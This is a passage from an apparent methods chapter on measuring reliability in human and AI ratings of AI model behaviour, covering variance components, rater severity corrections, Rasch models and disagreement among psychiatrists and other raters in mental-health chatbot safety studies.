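The first row applies to most rating studies, whatever their size. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) analyses an AI system's scores for 1,000 complaints, crossed with 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six orders of the answer options. Each combination occurred only once, so the four-way interaction could not be separated from the residual, even with 432,000 scores. Separating them requires repeated ratings. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore had AI judges score every response three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies from the first run, which made the judges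 look perfectly consistent. A human rater who remembers an earlier score and repeats it would cause the same error.

Missing rater identifiers are a bigger problem. In the previous section's invented evaluation, the model × rater variance was 0.03, and with three raters it contributed 0.03 / 3 = 0.010 to relative error. An analyst who didn't know which scores came from the same person would leave this variance in the residual and divide it by all 150 ratings, which gives 0.0002. The calculation would then miss almost all of the error from raters' tastes, even though that error would still affect the ranking.

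The crowdworker study *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* fitted equations with and without a rater term to the same data. After quality checks, 117 workers remained, each scoring nine of the 200 dialogues, so each dialogue received about five ratings. The reliability of a single rating was 0.00 on 17 of 18 dimensions when the equation had a term for dialogues only, and 0.12 to 0.30 when a rater term was added.

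The researchers' explanation, that leniency had hidden the differences between dialogues, is doubtful. Leniency counts as noise in both of their reliability figures, as part of the residual in the first and as a separate term in the denominator in the second. The two figures should therefore be about equal when workers receive dialogues at random. Krippendorff's alpha, which also makes no correction for leniency, was 0.14 to 0.28 on the same ratings. The software most likely returned zero in the simpler fits for numerical reasons. The rater term is still useful because it shows how much of the noise would cancel if every worker rated everything.

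### Interactions that the equation leaves out

Analysts sometimes omit an interaction term that the data would support. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with six diabetes specialists. Each specialist answered 24 questions about two of 12 patient cases, and the chatbot answered all 144 questions. Three of the specialists then scored each of the 288 responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told who had written it and without rating their own. The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58. The estimated difference was 0.782 points (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.872).

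In lme4's notation, their main equation was

```
score ~ responder + (1 | case) + (1 | rater)
```

where the responder is either the chatbot or a clinician. The case and rater terms move the scores of both responders by the same amount. They allow for difficult cases and strict raters, but not for raters who particularly like the chatbot's style or for cases that suit the chatbot. The equation also has no term for the individual response, although the three scores for one response have its strengths and faults in common. Nor does it have a term for the author, although only six people wrote the human responses and their average length ranged from 40 to 191 words. All of this variation ends up in the residual, so the calculation treats the 864 ratings as nearly independent evidence about the difference.

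The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.046 points, but it leaves out differences between raters in how much they preferred the chatbot. If those preferences had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an invented figure, then with six raters they alone would add a standard error of 0.4 / √6, or 0.16, and widen the interval to roughly 0.35 to 1.2. Such differences are plausible, because most of the raters could recognise the chatbot. Of their definite guesses about who had written a response, 87.5% were right, though one rater did no better than chance.

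The chatbot's lead would probably remain in a fuller analysis, since it generally scored higher than each of the six clinicians individually, but the size of the lead is less certain than the interval suggests. Guo and colleagues also averaged the three scores for each response and compared 144 matched pairs, finding a median difference of 0.82. Averaging accounts for the repeated scores per response, but the comparison still treats the pairs as independent, even though the same six clinicians wrote the human responses and rated both sets.

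In another study, the conclusion depended on this choice. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every rater scored every model on every sentence, for 6,960 ratings in all. The mean square for models was 11.85. Dividing it by the residual mean square of 0.64 gives a ratio of 18.62, which would make the differences between models highly significant. Dividing it by the model × rater mean square of 20.25 gives 0.59, which provides no evidence that the models differ. The second comparison is the right one if the three raters are meant to represent Bangla speakers in general.

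When the equation omits a source of variation, collecting more data can make false positives more common. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* simulates experiments in which the tested effect did not exist. With random intercepts only, the test wrongly found an effect in 7% of experiments with four repetitions and in 20% of those with 16. With the full set of random effects, the rate stayed at about 5 to 6%. The tests concerned interactions between experimental conditions, so the percentages don't carry over to comparisons of AI models, but the cause is the same. Extra observations shrink the calculated error without reducing the omitted variation.

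Items can cause the same trouble as raters. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, warns that equations with only random intercepts can give overly optimistic results, because a system may mark some questions reliably and others badly. Each extra component takes more data to estimate, so a full equation is not always possible. The Stanford AIMS Lab suggests keeping a term if it changes the conclusion that matters, such as the reliability figure or the ranking, whether or not the term is statistically significant.

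### Negative estimates

Analysis of variance estimates each variance component by subtraction, so an estimate can fall below zero when the true value or the sample is small, even though a variance cannot be negative. One estimate in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* was about −0.00000001, and setting it to zero changed nothing.

The problem is more serious for the emoji ratings, where the formula for the model variance begins with 11.85 − 20.25 and gives an estimate of about −0.01. The eight models' averages differed less than the raters' disagreements about the models would produce on their own. Yet Sadab and Sakhawat report a generalizability coefficient of 0.336 and calculate that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8. Using the raw variance of the eight averages as the model variance gives about 0.34, so they apparently counted rater noise as real differences between models. With the usual estimate,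 the coefficient would be zero, and they could not have used it to calculate how many raters are needed.

REML never returns a negative variance. It stops at zero, and the software usually warns that the fit is "singular". A zero from either method means that the study could not detect the component, whose true value may still be large enough to matter. Anand sets negative values to zero when reporting each source's share of the variance but keeps them when calculating error, so that rounding up one component does not distort the total. A Bayesian analysis avoids the zero by giving a range of small positive values.

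### Sparse and unbalanced data

Most evaluations with human raters leave some cells of the ratings table empty, because raters drop out or because a large study may deliberately give each person only part of the material. Mean squares are then hard to use, since the simple formulas require the same number of ratings in every cell.

ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability*, tested alternatives for studies with planned gaps. They compared Bayesian estimation with two maximum-likelihood methods. Ten Hove and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood with random effects, combined with confidence intervals from simulation, on all their criteria. *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, an earlier version of the work, limits that advice to continuous ratings. For yes/no ratings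 it found Bayesian estimation more accurate but slow, which is relevant to rubrics that only ask whether a response was acceptable.

Software will often produce estimates from very sparse data, so analysts should check which scores are missing before fitting an equation. Models need to share raters. If most raters score only one model, the few who score several supply nearly all the information about the model × rater interaction. Each rater also needs to score several responses from each model, because otherwise a dislike of the model is hard to distinguish from a dislike of one response. Likelihood methods work well when scores are missing at random, but if raters skip the responses they find most disturbing, the missing scores would have been the lowest ones, and the models that wrote those responses will look better than they are.

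### Coarse and skewed scales

All the calculations so far treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the scale that way. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers the assumption usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories.

Scores that pile up at one end are a bigger problem. Suppose two models deserve 4.0 and 4.8 on a 5-point scale. A neutral rater who could use decimals would score them 0.8 apart, but a rater who is lenient by one point would give both a 5. This rater is equally lenient toward both models, but the lost difference will appear in the analysis as a model × rater interaction. Skewed scores can also hide variation, as with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries.

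The usual remedy is an ordinal equation, which assumes that each response has a position on an unobserved continuous scale and that the rater reports a category according to which thresholds the position has passed. The variance components then describe variation on the continuous scale. If each rater has their own thresholds, a reluctance to award 5s shows up as a high top threshold rather than as low quality. Glas and colleagues combine such an equation with generalizability theory and fit both together. Their first example has four raters judging lesson recordings from 34 teachers on 35 four-category questions. Kishore recommends an ordinal equation as a check whenever a scale is short and many scores are at the floor or ceiling. But no equation can recover distinctions that raters never made, so if nearly everything gets a 5, the rubric needs changing.

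### Facets with few levels

Variance estimates are uncertain, and *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* notes that Brennan called this the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The uncertainty depends much more on the number of levels of each facet than on the number of ratings. Kishore's simulated data contained 7,200 ratings from only three AI raters. The estimated variance in severity between those raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. For the four wordings, the estimate was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

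Such wide intervals arise because three raters give only two independent differences from which to estimate how much raters in general differ. The next table shows the 95% interval for a variance, as a multiple of its estimate, in the ideal case where the effects are normally distributed and observed without any other noise.

| Number of levels | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39.5 × estimate |
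| 4 | 0.32 × estimate | 13.9 × estimate |
| 6 | 0.39 × estimate | 6.0 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |
| 30 | 0.63 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |

An interaction's degrees of freedom are the product of those of its factors. Kishore's interaction between responses and AI raters had 119 × 2 = 238, and its interval was narrow, from 0.126 to 0.191. A study that ranks a few models has far fewer. With four chatbots and three psychiatrists, the model × rater component has 3 × 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, however many messages the psychiatrists read, and even in the ideal case its interval would run from 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate.

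The number of models also limits how precisely the variance components can be estimated. In the small table at the start of this section, the coefficient of 0.80 has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.99. Even with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt setups), Anand's interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate.

*Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks*, a study in which people rated creativity, also found the rater variance somewhat unstable with three raters and much easier to estimate with four. It recommends at least four or five raters. According to the table above, that many are enough for the software to run smoothly, but the interval is still wide.

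The best remedy is to add more levels. Wordings are the cheapest to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Where extra raters are too expensive, an evaluator can use a Bayesian prior based on earlier studies. With three raters, the estimates will depend heavily on that prior, so it is wise to try several. The evaluator can also treat the raters as fixed and limit the conclusions to this panel's views.

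## Differences between raters

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement among professionals into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average, for example when some judges give longer sentences than others. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, for example when one judge is unusually hard on thieves and another on drunk drivers.

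Level noise corresponds to the rater variance component, which specialists in testing call severity. Pattern noise is too broad a category for ranking AI models, because each case that a rater judges is one model's response to one item. The rater may have a lasting pattern across items, a preference among models, or a reaction to a single response. These have different effects on a ranking, even when every rater rates every model:

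| Difference between raters | Variance component | Term in *Noise* | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist scores everything low | Rater (severity) | Level noise | None |
| One psychiatrist is strict about replies to suicidal users, whichever model wrote them | Item × rater | Pattern noise | None |
| One psychiatrist dislikes a particular chatbot's style | Model × rater | Pattern noise | Shrinks only with more raters |
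| One psychiatrist objects to a single response | Residual | Pattern noise | Shrinks with more ratings |

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also count passing moods as part of pattern noise, and an evaluator needs repeated ratings to tell a mood from a lasting pattern.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly on all eight factors despite 90 minutes of joint practice, with an ICC(2,1) between 0.087 and 0.295. The pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than the average of the eight, 0.21, probably because pooling counts differences between factors as signal. The table also shows each psychiatrist's average score.

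| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Magnitude of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
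| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists differed in more than general severity, because which of them was strictest depended on the factor. Psychiatrist C gave the lowest average rating on five factors but the highest on both harm factors.

Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about whether high harm scores like C's mean more harm or less. In their results, they write that higher scores mean more harm, and they conclude that C found the responses both more harmful and less helpful than A and B did. But in the appendix rubric, a 5 for magnitude means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means that the response contains nothing harmful or clearly discourages harmful action. Their methods section also gives 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best. The psychiatrists had the rubric on screen while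 scoring, so C, though strict about empathy and boundaries, most likely considered the responses safer than A and B did.

The high averages suggest a second reason for the low ICCs on harm. All three psychiatrists thought most of the responses were fairly safe, which left little real variation between responses for them to agree about.

Raters B and C were similarly severe, with overall averages of 3.76 and 3.64, but they gave the same score in only 31.5% of comparisons. B scored higher in 37% and C in 31%. A and C differed more in severity, with A scoring higher in 52% of comparisons and C in 15%.

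The raters differed most on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave nearly every response a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. In an interview after the scoring, C explained that a response had to explicitly remind the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, to earn a high score. A only required that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, which better measurement cannot resolve. The disagreement may also come partly from the rubric, which assigns a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A response that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer,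 and A on the referral. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately would show how much of the disagreement is about values.

The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and covered the psychiatrists' general approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and did not mark down harmless responses for offering little else. Psychiatrist B put empathy and practical next steps first, out of worry that a cold or generic reply would lead the user to close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about a user's circumstances.

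These accounts explain A's high scores and C's boundary scores well, but the harm scores less well, since A, the safety-first psychiatrist, was neither the strictest nor the most lenient on harm. Each orientation had only one representative, so the study does not show whether other safety-first psychiatrists would score as A did.

Some of the disagreement may arise because raters don't know who will receive the response. B pointed out that a rater has to imagine this person, and that two raters may imagine different people. This would produce an item × rater interaction even between psychiatrists with the same values. A short description of the user might reduce the interaction, though general-purpose chatbots often lack that information too.

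Disagreement was high for suicide and self-harm. The three scores for a response lay on average 0.598 points from their centre for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.137 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement, although the average for hallucinations in their table is slightly higher, at 0.602. Each area's average covers only nine messages, each answered by four models.

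A constant difference in severity would add about the same amount to every topic, so something else must explain the gap. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they think a chatbot should be. That would be an item × rater interaction, which cancels when chatbots are ranked but matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether a chatbot handles suicidal users well enough.

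There is little evidence on whether the three psychiatrists favoured different models. For magnitude of harm, their scores lay 0.55 points from their centre for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.37 points for GPT-5. They may have disagreed more about Claude, or they may all have scored GPT-5 near the top of the scale, where there is less room to differ. The published tables omit each psychiatrist's average score for each model, which would show whether they ranked the models differently.

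### A panel of 27 clinicians

A larger panel reached a similar level of agreement. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used AI to simulate vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI judge scored the chatbots' behaviour, and 27 clinicians gave a total of 488 ratings of single exchanges to check the judge. The clinicians' ICC(2,1) for concerning behaviour was 0.31.

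Low agreement therefore extends beyond the three psychiatrists at Stanford and their rubric, but it isn't inevitable, since the clinicians who used the VERA-MH rubric agreed much better. The figure of 0.31 doesn't separate the disagreement among the 27 into severity and pattern.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's rating and the AI judge's correlated at 0.49. They concluded that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. This standard is easy to meet because one clinician's rating is noisy. If clinicians are interchangeable, the average rating of a very large panel should correlate at about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with a single clinician's rating. The judge's correlation was lower than that, so its scores probably differed systematically from the clinicians' shared view.

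### Correcting scores for severity

Rater severity doesn't cancel out when raters see different models or a score has to meet a pass mark. In these cases, evaluators can estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it.

The usual method comes from item response theory, a family of equations that infer an unobserved quality from observed scores. The most popular version for raters is the many-facet Rasch equation. For response $n$, rater $j$ and criterion $c$ (such as coherence or accuracy), it gives the odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$:

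$$\log\frac{P_{ncjk}}{P_{ncj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_c - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\delta_c$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's threshold between the two scores. Suppose the quality is 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. When choosing between a 3 and a 4, a strict rater with severity 0.5 will choose the 4 about 62% of the time, and a lenient rater with severity −0.5 will do so about 82% of the time. Under the equation, both patterns are evidence of the same quality.

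The analyst needs individual scores with identifiers for the rater, the response and the criterion. Raters must overlap in the responses they score, because otherwise the analyst can't distinguish a strict panel from a poor set of responses. The analysis estimates an adjusted quality for each response and a severity for each rater. The thresholds also show which raters bunch their scores in the middle of the scale.

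*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the method to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, from 1 to 7. The sources included versions of several models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Agreement between raters was modest, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the criterion.

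Correcting for differences between raters changed the ranking. The model T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on reference summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that others had looked weak because their raters were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

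There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so their severity should already have mostly cancelled out of the raw averages. The analysts also fitted a separate equation for each model, because they could not estimate one with model as a facet. Without further steps to link them, the 19 equations may not put the models on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept.

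The results also point to the method's main limitation. The same rater's estimated severity varied from model to model, and one of the models that rose after the correction had received especially severe scores. A separate equation for that model cannot distinguish strict raters from raters who thought its summaries were worse. If the raters did think they were worse, the correction removes that opinion along with the raters' severity.

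The standard equation avoids this problem only by assuming that severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls that assumption potentially unrealistic when raters are biased towards or against particular people they assess. More elaborate equations can include such preferences, but estimating a preference doesn't show whether it is a mistake. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that practitioners in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the equation rather than looking for an equation that fits the data, so a rater whose severity keeps changing is a sign that the measurement has failed.

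The psychiatrists' scores show two other limits. C had the lowest overall average of the three, so a single severity estimate across all eight factors would make C look strict and raise all of C's scores, including the harm scores, which were already the highest. The analyst has to estimate severity separately for each factor here. Even then, C's many 2s for boundaries would remain indistinguishable from one another.

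### Values and averages

A rater's severity may also be information worth keeping. *VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, applies the Rasch equation to ratings of potential harm and interprets a rater's severity as sensitivity to harm. Adjusting all raters to average sensitivity is then a decision about how cautious the final scores should be.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters of different severity *should* give different scores to the same comment. On this view, each rater only needs to apply their own standard consistently.

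Jafari and colleagues object to averaging itself. If A's and C's standards for boundaries are both defensible, a score halfway between them represents neither. In a Stanford news article about the research, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that adding experts cannot help, whether there are 3 or 1,000, and that training a model on their average steers it towards an ideal that none of them holds. The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

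The objection is strongest for training, where a developer might teach a chatbot a compromise that no clinician would recommend. It is weaker for ranking, because adding experts does make the average more precise, and "which chatbot do psychiatrists rate higher on average?" is a meaningful question even if few of them hold the average view. But the average can hide disagreement between groups of clinicians, which may be what a buyer most needs to know about. Suppose safety-first clinicians give chatbot A a 4.4 and chatbot B a 3.7, while engagement-centred clinicians give A a 3.2 and B a 3.7. The averages are 3.8 and 3.7, almost a tie, although each group clearly prefers a different chatbot.

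An even split in a poll doesn't establish that psychiatrists form stable groups, because they may divide differently on every question. To find stable groups, researchers need to know whether the same people agree with each other across many responses. The DICES dataset offers more evidence of this kind.

### Who finds a conversation unsafe

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, and the remaining 104 had each rated every conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater's judgement was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

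A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Averaging over more members of the public would not remove this gap, because the two groups apply different standards.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) combined these ratings with a second set that included raters in India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of the Black raters judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. This difference is an item × rater interaction with an understandable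 cause, so treating it as noise would be a mistake.

Across all the conversations, the demographic differences were less simple. Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian equation with random effects for raters and conversations. Race by itself had no clear effect for most groups once the equation allowed for other characteristics. Race and gender together mattered more. East Asian women reported fewer safety problems than East Asian men, whereas White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. Younger raters judged more conversations unsafe than older ones did. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction for age, but the tables and the discussion support this one.)

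The most striking difference was in how strongly raters responded to serious harm. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would answer "unsafe" was 20% for conversations that experts considered benign and 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, the chance rose by 11 percentage points. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and they came from very different communities.

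Demographic categories also leave much of the variation unexplained. After the equation accounts for race, gender, age and education, the standard deviation between raters is about 0.81 on its underlying scale, compared with 0.87 between conversations. (Homan and colleagues report the exponentials of these figures.) Two raters from the same demographic group can therefore differ almost as much as two conversations do. Separate scores for each group would still average over most of the differences between individuals.

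These findings don't show that raters favour particular AI models, because all the conversations came from one chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error, bad task design and poor items.

Researchers already make judgements about this when they clean their data. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept repeating one answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected the suspicious cases by hand and removed 31 raters. An automatic rule against repeated answers would have flagged C's boundary scores, although C had a reason for them.

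### A test for shared or personal truth

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to find out which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. In their framework, a label depends on how ambiguous the item is, on the annotator's general tendencies and on passing influences such as fatigue. It may also depend on what the annotator believes the right answer to be. They write this personal truth as

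$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation of item $j$ that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s stable departure from it. In the language of generalizability theory, $\delta_{ij}$ is the lasting part of the interaction between a rater and the thing rated.

Estimating it takes more than one round of labels. Chew and colleagues used data in which four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, each annotator judged whether all four annotators' labels and reasons made sense, including their own, without being told who had written them.

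The researchers then split the variation in these 7,710 verdicts among the items, the people who wrote the labels, the people who judged them, and particular pairings of writer and judge. They take variation that comes mostly from items as evidence of a shared truth that is harder to see in some cases than in others, and variation that comes mostly from individual people and pairings as evidence of several personal truths, since some annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning and others don't.

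The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe the data better, but the result looks more mixed. The largest component reflects how readily each judge accepted answers in general, which is another form of severity and is compatible with a shared truth. The variance for pairings, the most direct sign of shared interpretations, is only a quarter of the variance for items. In four of the 16 pairings, a person judged their own earlier labels. People may well accept their own reasons more readily, and this alone would create some pairing variance. With only four annotators, all the estimates involving people are also very imprecise.

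A separate analysis supports the personal account somewhat better. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own answers were about a third lower. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers had identified ambiguous items from patterns in the annotations.

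Chew and colleagues caution that their test can provide evidence of several legitimate truths but can't prove that they exist. Two annotators may agree with each other and not with the rest because they share a shortcut, because they learned from the same examples, or because both are experts and the others are novices.

Evaluators could adapt the procedure to ratings of AI behaviour. Each psychiatrist would give a reason with every score and, some weeks later, judge everyone's scores and reasons with the names removed. If C still defended a 2 for boundaries and A still rejected it after reading the reason, their disagreement would probably not be due to a slip. A psychiatrist could still be consistently wrong, for example by reading the harm scale backwards, but the written reasons could reveal the mistake.

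### Whose judgement the ranking describes

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as *unwanted* variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. An evaluator can measure variability with variance components but can't determine from them whether it is unwanted. The same model × rater variance could come from careless scoring habits or from a serious disagreement about good care. This variance becomes error when the evaluator wants to generalize from a sample of raters to a wider universe of raters.

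Treating the raters as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient. The panel's average preference for a model becomes part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the model × rater term joins the model variance at the top of the fraction:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mr}/n_r + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}} \qquad E\rho^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mr}/n_r}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mr}/n_r + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

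The next table gives the coefficients for the invented evaluation with 50 items and three raters, using the original model × rater variance and one ten times as large. In both cases, the model variance is 0.10 and the rest of the relative error is 0.037.

| Model × rater variance | Raters random | Raters fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

When the three raters disagree more, their ranking is a worse guide to what other raters would think. But it is a more reliable measure of what these three think on average, because their preferences spread the models further apart. Both coefficients in the bottom row describe the same ratings. A clinic choosing a chatbot for the three consultants who gave those ratings could reasonably quote 0.84, but a company advertising that "psychiatrists prefer" its chatbot would have to quote 0.42, because its claim covers other psychiatrists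 too.

Fixing the raters also removes their severity from the error in a pass mark, since the clinic is not concerned with how strict other consultants would be. In the original example, with the smaller interaction, this raises the dependability coefficient from 0.30 to 0.48.

Analysing raters by group is a compromise between these two choices. The evaluator treats the groups as fixed, because each group's view matters in itself, and the people within each group as a random sample. The model × rater variance then splits into differences between groups and differences among members of the same group, and only the second part is error in a group's ranking of the models.

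How much this helps depends on whether the chosen groups capture the real disagreement. Suppose the model × rater variance is the larger value, 0.30, and the evaluator recruits three raters from each of two clinical orientations. If orientation accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30, each group's ranking has a coefficient of 0.81. If it accounts for only 0.03, the coefficient is 0.51, not much better than the 0.42 for three raters drawn without regard to orientation, because most of the disagreement is between individuals who share an orientation.

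Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start rating, and labelling the ratings by framework instead of merging them. This is better than inferring frameworks from interviews afterwards, when the experts are explaining scores they have already given. But each framework needs several raters. With one psychiatrist per orientation, as in their study, an evaluator can describe how the psychiatrists differ but can't tell how much of the difference comes from their orientations.

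## Differences between items and between a model's own responses

Even if psychiatrists agreed on every rating, their ranking of the models could be misleading if the messages happened to be unrepresentative. In this invented example, two models each answer four messages, and enough people rate the responses that the raters' noise averages out.

| Item | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
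| Grief | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| Exam stress | 4.6 | 4.0 | +0.6 |
| Self-harm | 3.4 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Delusion | 1.8 | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| **Mean** | 3.65 | 3.55 | +0.1 |

If the evaluator had picked a harder message about self-harm, and each model had scored a full point lower on it, both averages would have fallen by 0.25 and A would still lead by 0.1. The item's main effect cancels, as it does in any crossed comparison.

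The model × item interaction doesn't cancel. A responds better than B to grief and much worse to delusions, so its lead depends on how many messages of each kind the evaluator happened to choose. If a second message about a delusion replaces the one about exam stress, and A scores 2.0 on it and B 3.4, A's average drops to 3.0 and B's only to 3.4, which puts B ahead.

The last column of the table is enough to estimate this risk. The four differences have a standard deviation of 1.05, so their mean has a standard error of 1.05 / √4, or 0.53, which is five times A's lead. The averages alone show neither this uncertainty nor the more useful finding that A responds badly to people with delusions.

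Part of the model × item interaction stops being error if the evaluator fixes the mix of topics in advance. In the invented evaluation from earlier sections, the model × item variance was 0.40, and with 50 items it added 0.008 to relative error. If 0.30 of the 0.40 comes from differences between topics, and every version of the test uses the same mix of topics, only the other 0.10 is error, and it adds 0.002. But the choice of mix can then change which model scores higher. Model A leads by 0.1 when the four topics have equal weight, but model B leads by 0.4 for a clinic where half the messages involve delusions and the other three topics share the rest equally.

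### The interaction in human ratings

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), for example, sent 15 models the same script of 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The user starts out stressed and worried about online tracking, and ends up convinced that the chatbot is his ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students rated all 449 responses; one is missing because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering. Their main scale, the recognition stage, runs from 1, where the model treats the user's fears as ordinary questions about technology, to 4, where it consistently treats them as a clinical problem. The researchers used the median of the four ratings.

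GPT-5.1 Thinking first reached stage 3 on day 14, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 21. But Opus 4.1 settled at stage 4 on day 22, two days before GPT-5.1 Thinking did. A test made of the first 20 messages would therefore put GPT-5.1 Thinking ahead on this scale, and a test made of messages 22 to 29 would put Opus 4.1 narrowly ahead. (A higher stage isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for reaching a clinical framing by day 3, when the user had reported little more than stress and a bad night.)

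No one seems to have published an estimate of the model × item variance for human ratings of how appropriately AI models behave. Two studies of other qualities give a rough idea of its size.

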